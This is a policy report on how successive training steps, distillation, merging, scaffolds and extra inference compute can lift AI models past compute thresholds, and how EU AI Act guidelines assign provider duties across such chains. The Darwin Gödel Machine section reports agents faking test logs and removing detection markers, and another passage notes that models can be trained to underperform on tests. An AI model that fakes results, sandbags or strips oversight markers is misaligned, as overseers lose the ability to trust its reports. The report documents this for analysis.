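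Distillation followed by reinforcement learning has worked better than distillation alone. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists several models that other developers made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled models. One, built on the 32-billion-parameter student, scored 79.7% on AIME 2024, up from 72.6% and almost exactly R1's own score. Three built on the seven-billion-parameter student scored between 59.1% and 69.8%, up from 55.5%.

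The gains from the two methods overlap a good deal. On the 32-billion-parameter base, reinforcement learning alone reached 47.0%, distillation alone reached 72.6%, and both together reached 79.7%. Reinforcement learning therefore added only about seven points after distillation, although different teams ran the training and there was less room left for improvement. With both methods, a much smaller model matched its teacher in mathematics but did not surpass it. DeepSeek draws a similar conclusion in *DeepSeek-R1*, calling distillation economical but expecting further advances to need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

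Repeated training on unfiltered output can also make models worse, an effect known as model collapse. Part of the cause is simple sampling. If a teacher does something once in a million answers, the chance that it never appears in 800,000 samples is

(1 − 10^−6)^800,000 ≈ 45%.

A student trained only on a teacher's samples can't learn what those samples leave out, so it can't pass that material on to the next student. Over many rounds, rare facts and unusual methods disappear while common mistakes remain. The loss is worst when each model learns only from the previous model's output. Mixing in original text keeps rare material available, and so does starting each round from a base that has already learned from such text, as DeepSeek did when it went back to V3's base.

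Correctness checks remove many of the mistakes but don't restore what the sampled answers left out. They work best in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. If each company in a chain distills from the previous company's model, the models could therefore stay as good or improve in those subjects while getting worse in history or medicine, where errors are harder to filter out.

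## Tools and agent software around an unchanged model

Every earlier step produced a model with new parameters. Company F, the last in the worked chain, writes a scaffold without changing the parameters, so the chain's training total stays at 11.0 units. Scaffolds have raised scores a lot in some experiments and hardly at all in others, and the gain seems to depend largely on how good the model already was.

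### What such additions were worth in 2023

Davidson and colleagues, who proposed the compute-equivalent gain, estimated it from published papers and ran no experiments of their own. They looked for cases in which a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. In each case, the gain is at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's. When a paper had several such pairs on one test, they normally used the highest ratio.

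Toolformer is a simple example. Its developers fine-tuned a model of under seven billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. The model had taken about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, yet it beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10^23, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. The gain is therefore at least

(3.1 × 10^23) / (1.5 × 10^22) ≈ 20.

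Toolformer learned to use its tools with about 10^19 FLOP of training, a millionth of the European threshold. It didn't improve significantly at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. The two models came from different families, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

The table gives the range of gains for each type of enhancement. These gains come from the tests where each technique did best, and many were much lower on other tests.

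| Type | Examples | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Compute per answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tools | Calculator, web browser, text retrieval | Over 13 to over 43 | 0.01–3.3% | 1–1.1 |
| Prompting | Solved examples, step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 to over 26 | None | 5–50 |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 | None | About 80 |
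| Choosing among answers | A second model that rates each answer | About 6 to over 26 | 0.001–0.45% | 1–200 |
| Better fine-tuning data | Cleaned scientific papers, a teacher's answers | About 5 to over 3,900 | 0.04–10% | 1 |

There is only one estimate for scaffolding because the measure can't be applied when scaffolding lets a language model do something that no amount of training compute would let it do alone. Davidson and colleagues describe one such case, an agent that searched the web, planned chemical experiments and controlled laboratory equipment.

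Some of the other figures are probably too high. Asking a model to reason step by step had an estimated gain of about 9 on several tests of Google's PaLM models, but the largest PaLM was trained on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. Estimates from another family of models were between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests, though those tests also involved less mathematics, where this kind of prompting helps most.

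Combining enhancements produced the highest gains. A web browser together with a method for choosing the best of several answers had a gain of over 220 on a test of truthfulness. However, Davidson and colleagues doubted the individual figures and didn't know whether the total gain from combining enhancements had a limit.

### An agent that edits its own software

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a long series of such additions. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that a change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tries each change and measures the result.

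It starts with a coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model inside, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays the same throughout the run on SWE-bench. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
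3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more on SWE-bench, and the most promising agents attempt another 140.
5. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

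w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent.

After 80 iterations, the best agent had raised the score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified. In a separate run on Polyglot, where agents solve programming exercises in several languages using OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran three restricted versions:

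| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full method | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

When the starting agent wrote every change, the SWE-bench score rose by 19 points instead of 30. Most of the improvement therefore came from repeated editing and testing, and up to 11 points came from agents getting better at editing themselves. Keeping only the latest agent almost eliminated the gain, because one bad change made every later change harder.

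The full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for each of the last two versions. It didn't beat the best open software written by people, OpenHands, which scored 51.0% with the same model on the same 200 tasks. On the full Polyglot test, the gain was smaller than the table suggests, from 14.2% for the starting agent to 30.7% for the best one. Some drop is likely when researchers pick the best agent by its score on only 50 tasks.

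### Six changes in one line of descent

The best SWE-bench agent came from six successive changes to the starting agent's code:

| Change | What it added |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reject a solution that is empty or changes only test files, and try again up to three times |
| 2 | View selected lines of a file instead of the whole file |
| 3 | Replace one passage of a file instead of overwriting all of it |
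| 4 | Summarize earlier work when the conversation gets too long for the model |
| 5 | Write up to three solutions, test each, and keep the best |
| 6 | Show the model its earlier solutions and test results before it tries again |

None of these changes is a remarkable invention, but together they added 30 points, an average of five each. The score fell twice along the way before later changes took it to a new high. A developer who discarded every change that lowered the score would have missed this sequence of improvements.

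Changes 1, 5 and 6 also let the agent do more work on each task, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run. Part of the gain therefore came from extra computation during use.

The finished software also worked with some other models. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into it, the score rose from 19.0% with the starting agent to 59.5%. With o3-mini, it rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. They conclude that the improvements are general, but the results from the Polyglot run are weaker evidence for this. The agent from that run raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on Polyglot only from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%.

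The starting agent was deliberately basic, which left a lot to fix. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines. The starting agent's 19.0% was on a different set of tasks, but the gap suggests that most of the gain with this model could have come from simple, well-designed software.

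Selecting changes by their scores can also reward cheating. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the work, describes an agent that faked a log of tests it had never run and later relied on that log. In a separate experiment, the researchers then made honest tool use the goal. Some agents fixed the problem, but others removed the markers the researchers used to detect it.

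### Later self-editing agents

The original method prefers parents with high scores, but *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will become. Its method therefore estimates an agent's potential from its descendants' scores. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine's result as 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks.

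*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) introduces what seems to be the strongest successor. Earlier systems usually based each change on one failed task. This one can also compare an agent's work on several tasks, or show the agent how another from a different line of descent handled the same task. The second method is a software counterpart to merging, since it can combine improvements that arose separately.

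*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives scores of 78.3% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot for a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues, apparently this one. The system used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model from Alibaba that is much newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the difference from the original 50.0% isn't all due to better software. With only 60 tasks, each one is also worth 1.7 points. Liu and colleagues prove that their method improves agents faster, but the proof assumes that the effects of separate changes add up, which is the assumption most in doubt for a long chain of small steps.

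In all these systems, the agent changes, but people set the rules for improving it. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to tasks other than programming and lets the agent rewrite the procedure that produces its successors.

### What a scaffold adds to a newer model

Software improvements are less useful if the next model makes them unnecessary. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* collects SWE-bench Verified scores for different pairs of models and scaffolds. The table adds Zhang and colleagues' OpenHands score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

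| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | Newer Claude model (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-agent | 33.6 | – |
| SWE-agent with extra tools | 49.0 | 73.2 (Opus 4) |
| OpenHands | 53.0 | 77.6 (Opus 4.5) |
| PatchPilot | 53.6 | – |
| mini-SWE-agent | – | 76.8 (Opus 4.5) |

The best scaffold beat the worst by 20 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the elaborate OpenHands beat the 100-line mini-SWE-agent by less than one point with Opus 4.5. The gap shrank by more than can be explained by scores near 80% leaving less room for improvement. Moving from the worst scaffold to the best removed 30% of the older model's failures, while moving from mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands removed only about 3% of Opus 4.5's. The comparison is uneven because it covers more scaffolds for the older model.

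Changing the model made a much larger difference. SWE-agent with extra tools gained 24 points when Opus 4 replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine gained in 80 iterations.

Automated search has also produced only small improvements over good existing agent software. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a system that searches for better scaffolds for Terminal-Bench 2. With Claude Opus 4.6, its scaffold scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for a strong hand-built one. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, against 35.5% for the next-best agent. These gains of about 2 points were much smaller than the gap of almost 39 points between the two models.

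*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the code of eleven systems, offers a hypothesis that could explain the scores above. An agent needs a few basic parts to work at all, such as a way to run commands and see the results. The first additions after that raise its success rate quickly, and later ones mostly help with safety and ease of use. If the hypothesis is right, developers can't keep adding software improvements to a strong model and expect similar gains each time.

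Training can also teach a model behavior that a scaffold used to supply. In 2022 people had to prompt a model to reason step by step, whereas reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to write long reasoning by itself. Cursor trained Composer 2 with the same tools it would have when deployed. The model then needs less outside software to produce the behavior, and the added training counts toward the training total, though it may still be very small.

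Scaffolds around the same model can solve different tasks, which average scores don't show. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks (82.1%) with each of two scaffolds, but each scaffold solved six tasks that the other missed, so together they solved 38. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds around an older model, GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. The best scaffold solved 147, and all five together solved 184.

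Different scaffolds solve different tasks partly by luck, since a second run with the same scaffold would also solve a few different tasks. A user who ran every scaffold would still need a way to pick the right answer. But if a program can check the answers, combining scaffolds can add capability even when no single one is better than the rest.

### Spending more compute on each answer

Trying several scaffolds, reasoning for longer and choosing among many answers are all ways to use more compute after training. In a 2023 report, *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson studied the trade-off between compute used to train a model and compute used to run it, known as inference compute. In later work, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is optimal usually reduces the training compute needed by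 a factor of about 100. In mathematics and programming, they estimate that increasing inference compute by a factor of 100,000 to a million can reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

The experiments Davidson and colleagues collected allow a rough check. If multiplying inference compute by k gives a compute-equivalent gain of G, the average gain for each tenfold increase in that compute is G^(1/log₁₀ k).

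| Method | Increase in inference compute, k | Gain, G | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree-search agent on programming problems | 80 | Over 10 | 3.4 |
| Rating 100 solutions to each maths problem | 200 | Over 26 | 4.1 |
| AlphaCode, a million solutions instead of a thousand | 1,000 | Over 100 | 4.6 |

These rates are at or near the lower end of the range from Pistillo and Villalobos. The gains are minimums, so the real rates could be higher. The gains also come from older models and from tests that suit repeated attempts.

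AlphaCode shows why replacing training compute with extra samples can take less inference compute than the sample count suggests. A model with 284 million parameters that generated a million solutions beat one with 8.7 billion parameters that generated a thousand, despite using about a hundredth of the training compute. The small model generated 1,000 times as many solutions, but each took about 1/31 as much compute, so its total inference compute was only about 33 times that of the larger model.

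More recent results don't fit a single rate. A majority vote over 64 answers barely helped GPT-4o on AIME. Voting doesn't help when the most common answer is wrong. AlphaCode, by contrast, could discard programs that failed sample tests. V3.2-Speciale still trailed Gemini 3 Pro on tests of knowledge despite its long reasoning, since extra thinking helps little with facts a model never learned.

The cost also depends on how often people use the model. Take one that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, and writes 20,000 tokens for an ordinary answer. At two operations per parameter for each token, the answer needs

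2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^4) ≈ 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP.

Using 1,000 times as much compute on a hard problem takes 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, so someone could solve almost seven million problems this way before using 10^25 FLOP. A company serving the public may use less compute by training a better model. But someone who needs only a few difficult answers can get extra performance with a tiny fraction of the compute needed for training.

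### Why training totals miss these gains

A sum of training FLOP includes only the computation that produces a model's parameters, and a scaffold doesn't change those parameters. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a lot of computation to search for better software, but none of it trained Claude, so the agent that scored 20% and the one that scored 50% have the same training compute.

The same is true of company F. If its scaffold had a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on some task, the system would perform that task like a model trained with 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. F's recorded total would still be 1.1 × 10^25, or 1.1 × 10^26 in the American version. If F had started from A's original model instead, the system could perform like one trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP while its total stayed at 6 × 10^24, below the European threshold.

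Pistillo and Villalobos note that neither the European threshold nor Biden's executive order counted inference compute, and they recommend taking it into account. Inference compute is harder to count than another training step, because each user can decide how much to spend on a question after the developer has finished training the model and released it. A developer could report the most compute it expects anyone to use, but it can't control how much others use with an open-weight model.

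Developing a scaffold is becoming harder to distinguish from using it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which improves its own tools while working on a software problem. A regulator who wanted to count each new version would have to track changes made during a task.

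## European Union rules for developers and for those who modify their models

The European Union adds up the compute used across a model's history to decide whether the model is over its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. When a company modifies a model, the European Commission decides whether that company is responsible for the modified model mainly by comparing the compute the company used with the compute used to train the original. A chain of modifications can therefore take a model past the threshold without any company clearly having the duties that apply above it.

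### The AI Act and the Commission's guidelines

Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk. Its provider, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to meet these duties. Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

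Article 51(2) doesn't list what counts toward the training compute total. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the total includes activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) gives the details. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

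A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can still argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission considers, among other things, how far the model exceeds the threshold. It treats the standard for "most advanced" as changing over time, so a provider whose model had used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, like the final model in the worked chain, would have a reasonable case in 2026. The duties apply while the Commission decides.

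The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It could use this power on a model that had become unusually capable through many small training steps. But the Commission, or the scientific panel that can alert it, would first have to notice the model.

### What counts towards the total

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. An annex to the guidelines gives examples of what to include and what a provider may leave out.

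| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Training that updates the model's own parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training the models that go into a merge, or whose parameters a new model starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a distillation teacher | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
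| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Tests that measure the model without improving it | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

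In the worked chain, company E must count the 0.1 units used to run its teacher but not the 200 units used to train it. If E made the teacher's answers public, it would not have to count the 0.1 units either. E would also have trouble calculating the 0.1, since the developer of a closed model may not reveal how many parameters it uses. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a draft from April 2025, explicitly allowed reasonable estimates for data from another company's model. The final version relies on its general 30% margin of error instead.

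The annex includes the training of merged models but doesn't specify how to treat a shared ancestor. Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base once and then adding the training unique to each parent, which gives the chain's 10.5 units at D's merge. They would make an exception when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from existing models, and count only the largest of them. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. They admit that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission did not adopt this exception.

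These inclusions and exclusions apply when a provider determines whether its model poses systemic risk. For a model that does not, the European Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" as training compute. E's step would then be 0.4 units instead of 0.5, since running the teacher doesn't update the student.

It is less clear whether the narrower definition covers the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues would count them, because the attempts depend on the model's current state and have little value for training a different model. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it about 10^11, so leaving out the compute used to play the games would reduce the total more than 500-fold. The imbalance is probably much smaller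 for language models, but company C could still report well under 1.8 units if it counted only the updates.

### A developer's later work on its own model

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run. Anything the provider later does to the model, or pays someone else to do, counts as part of the same model, both before and after release. The Commission's April draft guidelines would have treated a developer's modification of its own model as a distinct model with systemic risk if it used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the final version applies its compute test for new models only to modifications by other companies.

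DeepSeek's series from V3 to V3.2 would therefore be one model, with a running total of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2025. A provider has to track this total throughout the model's lifecycle and notify the Commission if it passes the threshold. DeepSeek-V4 started a new total because it had its own pre-training run.

If a single company had taken every step in the worked chain, its model would pass 10^25 FLOP at the merge. The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of the merge, or earlier if it already knew that the merge would take the model past that threshold. When independent companies split the same work, it is no longer certain that this duty applies.

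The lifecycle rule can also give a developer more time to comply. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, and the European Commission applies this deadline to a model's entire lifecycle. If V3 was on the EU market when DeepSeek released it in December 2024, V3.2, released a year later, would seem to get the 2027 deadline too. A model from a new pre-training run would not, so developers have a temporary legal reason to keep improving an old base.

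### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For ordinary further training, this reduces to a comparison of training tokens. If the model has P active parameters, D tokens went into the original and the modifier adds D′, the ratio is

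(6 × P × D′) / (6 × P × D) = D′/D.

A company can add up to 5 trillion tokens to a model trained on 15 trillion and stay under the threshold, whatever the model's size. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same training data takes more compute on a large model, so a threshold set at a fixed amount of compute would treat large and small models differently.

Some modifiers won't know how much compute the original took and won't be able to estimate it. They use a fixed amount instead:

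| Original model | Substitute threshold for the modification |
|---|---:|
| Poses systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) |
| Does not pose systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) |

The figure of 10^23 FLOP is the level above which the Commission generally considers a model that generates language to be general-purpose.

The substitute can be much stricter than the normal criterion. Company B can use 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP before it reaches a third of A's compute. If B could neither find out nor estimate A's compute, its limit would be 60 times lower, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP it actually used would be 45 times that limit. Even a typical fine-tuning run, at 1% of A's compute, would use 6 × 10^22 FLOP and make B a provider. Modifiers therefore have a strong incentive to learn how much compute the original model used, and developers of open models often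 publish the parameter and token counts needed to estimate it.

The European Commission drew the line at a third because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly and to use enough new data to justify duties on copyright and documentation. It also argues that if the original model already posed systemic risk, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of such a large change. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden.

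These are good reasons to expect a large modification to matter, but they don't rule out that a smaller one could matter too. The training that produced R1-Zero greatly improved its mathematics, yet a different company doing that training would have used only about a ninth of the compute needed to reach the Commission's one-third threshold. The broader test of significant change could still make that company a provider, because the threshold is only indicative. The FAQ leaves less room for this, since it describes modifiers as becoming providers "specifically when" they use more than a third.

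A modifier that becomes a provider has limited ordinary duties. It must document its own changes and summarize its own training data, but it doesn't have to reconstruct the original model's history. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

### How the rule applies to Composer

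Composer 2 is fairly easy to classify. Cursor's own training apparently took about nine times the compute of the one-third threshold, so Cursor would be the provider if it offers the model in the EU. The estimated total of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP also triggers the presumption of systemic risk.

Cursor might argue that a coding model is too specialized to be general-purpose. The April draft gave this some support by using a model trained only on code as an example of a narrow one. Hacker and Holweg disagree in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, an academic paper that discusses the draft. They think a model that can write code for finance, healthcare, defence and infrastructure performs a wide range of tasks. In the July guidelines, the Commission treats code as a kind of text and no longer lists coding among its examples of narrow abilities. This weakens the argument for exempting Composer, though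 a model that could do only a narrow set of tasks would still be exempt.

### Who is responsible for the worked chain

The chain is a much harder case than Composer because each step is smaller. The table gives compute in units of 10^24 FLOP and compares each company's own training with two possible original models. D's immediate parent is B's model, which D fine-tuned before the merge.

| Company | Own compute | Share of immediate parent | Share of A's model | Total for the result |
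|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| B | 1.5 | 25% | 25% | 7.5 |
| C | 1.8 | 24% | 30% | 9.3 |
| D | 1.2 | 16% | 20% | 10.5 |
| E | 0.5 | 5% | 8% | 11.0 |
| F | 0 | 0% | 0% | 11.0 |

D's merged model is the first to exceed 10^25 FLOP, so it is presumed under the Act to pose systemic risk. Yet on a literal reading of the guidelines, it may have no provider. A is the provider of its own 6.0-unit model, but that model's lifecycle does not include work that other companies did for themselves. B, C, D and E all stay below the one-third threshold above which a company that modifies a model becomes a provider. F builds an AI system around the model, so it can have duties under the Act's rules for systems, but not normally under its rules for models.

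This is an interpretation of the text, not a ruling by the Commission or a court, and it could still be argued that someone is responsible. The strongest case is against D, because taking a model over the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk could itself be a significant change in systemic risk, however little compute D used. D could reply that crossing a legal threshold changes nothing about the model, and that the merge might even have made the model worse.

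The one-third criterion might also apply to D, depending on how the Commission treats a merge. If B's model is the original, D has added 3.0 units (1.2 of its own and 1.8 from C), or 40% of the 7.5 that B's model took. If C's model is the original, D has added only 1.2 units to 9.3, or 13%. The guidelines don't specify which parent of a merged model is the original, so D's duties could depend on which one it names.

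Another possibility is that A remains responsible. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers this from the fact that the Commission doesn't address modifications below the threshold, with an exception for companies that market the modified model under their own name. But A may not know what the others did, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to report back. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to demand reports and audit rights. This is difficult for companies that release open models, since extra restrictions can disqualify them from the Act's exemptions for free and open-source releases.

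Under the exception for a company's own name, D and many others who modify models would count as providers, however small their changes. That fits badly with the Commission's aim of sparing most developers. Hacker and Holweg also favor a rule about names, by analogy with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but they would let a company avoid it by choosing an invented name such as "UnicornGPT".

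The European Commission's April draft addressed this more clearly, with a rule that is not in the final guidelines. A modifier would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if the original was below 10^25 FLOP, the original and the modification together exceeded it, and the modifier knew or should have known the original's total. D would have met this test if it knew the lineage. The Commission reasoned that nobody would have assessed the original for systemic risk, so someone had to assess the model that crossed the threshold. Hacker and Holweg welcomed the rule because it would have stopped companies from avoiding these duties by dividing development among themselves.

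Even the draft would have placed the duties on D alone. E starts from a model that already poses systemic risk. The draft would have applied the duties to someone modifying such a model only if the modification used more than about 3.3 units, and E uses 0.5.

F could also become responsible for E's model without training anything. Suppose E releases the model outside the EU and clearly forbids its use in the EU. If F then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the European Commission would consider F the provider of the model, which has 11.0 units of training compute.

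### What "original model" means

The Commission never defines the "original model" in the one-third criterion. For company C, it could be B's model, from which C started, or A's, the first release in the chain. The choice makes a large difference in a long chain. If each company uses a fraction s of the original's compute, n steps multiply the total by

(1 + s)^n if the original is always the immediate parent, or

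1 + n × s if it is always the first release.

On the immediate-parent reading, eight steps of just under a third multiply the total compute by almost ten, since (4/3)^8 = 9.99. On the first-release reading, the same growth takes 27 steps, since 1 + 27/3 = 10. Starting from A's 6.0 units, either route ends at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the European threshold, without any company's step reaching one third.

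Under the immediate-parent reading, the steps can also grow. By the eighth, a company could use about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the entire threshold, and still be under a third of the parent model's total. Under the first-release reading, no company in the chain could use more than 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP without reaching the one-third line.

C's modification could be measured against A's first release or against B's version. If B's change is too small to make B a provider, then arguably B has not created a new model and A's is still the original when C starts work, which favors A's release. But C may know nothing about A, and the Commission used a relative threshold to measure how much a modification adds to the model the modifier started with, which fits B's version better.

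Neither reading combines the training compute of different companies. If the Commission compared the compute used for all changes since the first release with A's compute, B and C together would reach 3.3 units, or 55%, and C would exceed the threshold. That would stop the chain from growing unnoticed, but C would take on a provider's duties partly because of training that B had done.

It is also unclear whether several modifications by one company are counted together. Suppose C follows its 1.8 units of reinforcement learning with another 1.0. The first round is 24% of the compute used for the model it started from, and the second is 11%. Together they are 37% of the compute used for B's model. Orrick notes that the guidelines don't address this and advises companies to keep a running record of their modifications, since both the Act and the guidelines emphasize cumulative compute and a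 model's whole lifecycle. The advice is sensible for C, but C's records would not include later modifications by D or E.

### Tests that don't depend on compute alone

Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test for deciding when a modifier becomes a provider. They would keep the one-third line and add "consequence scanning", a structured check for serious new risks, and either could make the modifier a provider. The check comes from Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection.

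They considered relying on risk alone, but judged that requiring every company that fine-tunes a model to prove the model had not become more dangerous would be too burdensome for many smaller companies. They also rejected a test based only on compute, because even slight fine-tuning can cause widespread harmful behavior, and some changes involve no training. A model connected to a company's ordinary archive would normally pass their check, but one connected to the files of a nuclear oversight agency probably would not.

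This test would work well for a step like Cognition's SWE-2.1, where further training more than doubled the model's score on exploiting software vulnerabilities. A check for new risks could detect that change regardless of how much compute Cognition had used. The test could also apply to F's scaffold, which the one-third criterion can never cover. Hacker and Holweg would generally presume that a model distilled from one above a threshold has inherited its capabilities, so E could not rely on the small size of its step.

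The hybrid test is less reliable when danger builds up gradually. If ten companies modified a model in turn, each might honestly find that it had added no major risk compared with the model it received, even if the tenth model was much more dangerous than the first. They would notice the increase only if they compared their models with a much earlier version. The test also relies on each company to judge its own changes, and a company that finds a serious risk takes on more duties.

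*A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes measuring the change in behavior directly by comparing two models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions. It also considers indirect measures, such as the compute and data used for fine-tuning. A direct comparison would detect a change that used little compute and data but had large effects, though it requires running tests on both models.

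Erben and colleagues discuss two replacements for compute as the basis of the threshold. A limit based on training cost would be easy to understand, but it would need regular adjustment as computing gets cheaper, and there is no standard way to decide whether salaries and experiments count. It would also leave the same problem of adding up several companies' spending. A limit based on test scores would avoid that problem because it would apply to the finished model, regardless of who built it. But scores depend on how testers phrase their questions, developers can train a model to underperform, and nobody can measure scores before training.

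Erben and colleagues therefore prefer to keep compute as the measure and raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, with reviews twice a year, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. When one company builds on another's training, they would require notification once the combined total is reasonably certain to exceed the threshold. This requirement resembles the rule that the Commission dropped from its draft, but at 10^26 FLOP it would not cover the European version of the worked chain or, by the earlier estimates, Composer 2 or 2.5.

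They also say that compute thresholds would become useless for preventing harm if companies kept reusing old base models and greatly improved them with further training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but DeepSeek's results in competition mathematics by the end of that year are at least a partial sign.

### The position in December 2026

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request information, test models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers concern the duties of providers, so they are of limited use when no company in a chain of training steps is clearly a provider.

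The Act allows the Commission to change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation, and according to the Commission's FAQ, it must do so when technology requires it. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, sought to delay many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not propose a new compute threshold.

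The one-third criterion may need attention sooner. In July 2025 the European Commission believed few modifications were large enough to meet it, called it "primarily forward-looking", and left open the possibility of changing its approach as modifications grew. Less than a year later, Cursor had apparently exceeded it many times over. In June 2026 CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a report on AI systems that change after release, still called for the Act's implementation to cover their entire lifecycle. CERRE considers general-purpose and agentic systems particularly difficult because their purpose and risk category are harder to determine.

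## California, New York and the 10^26 line

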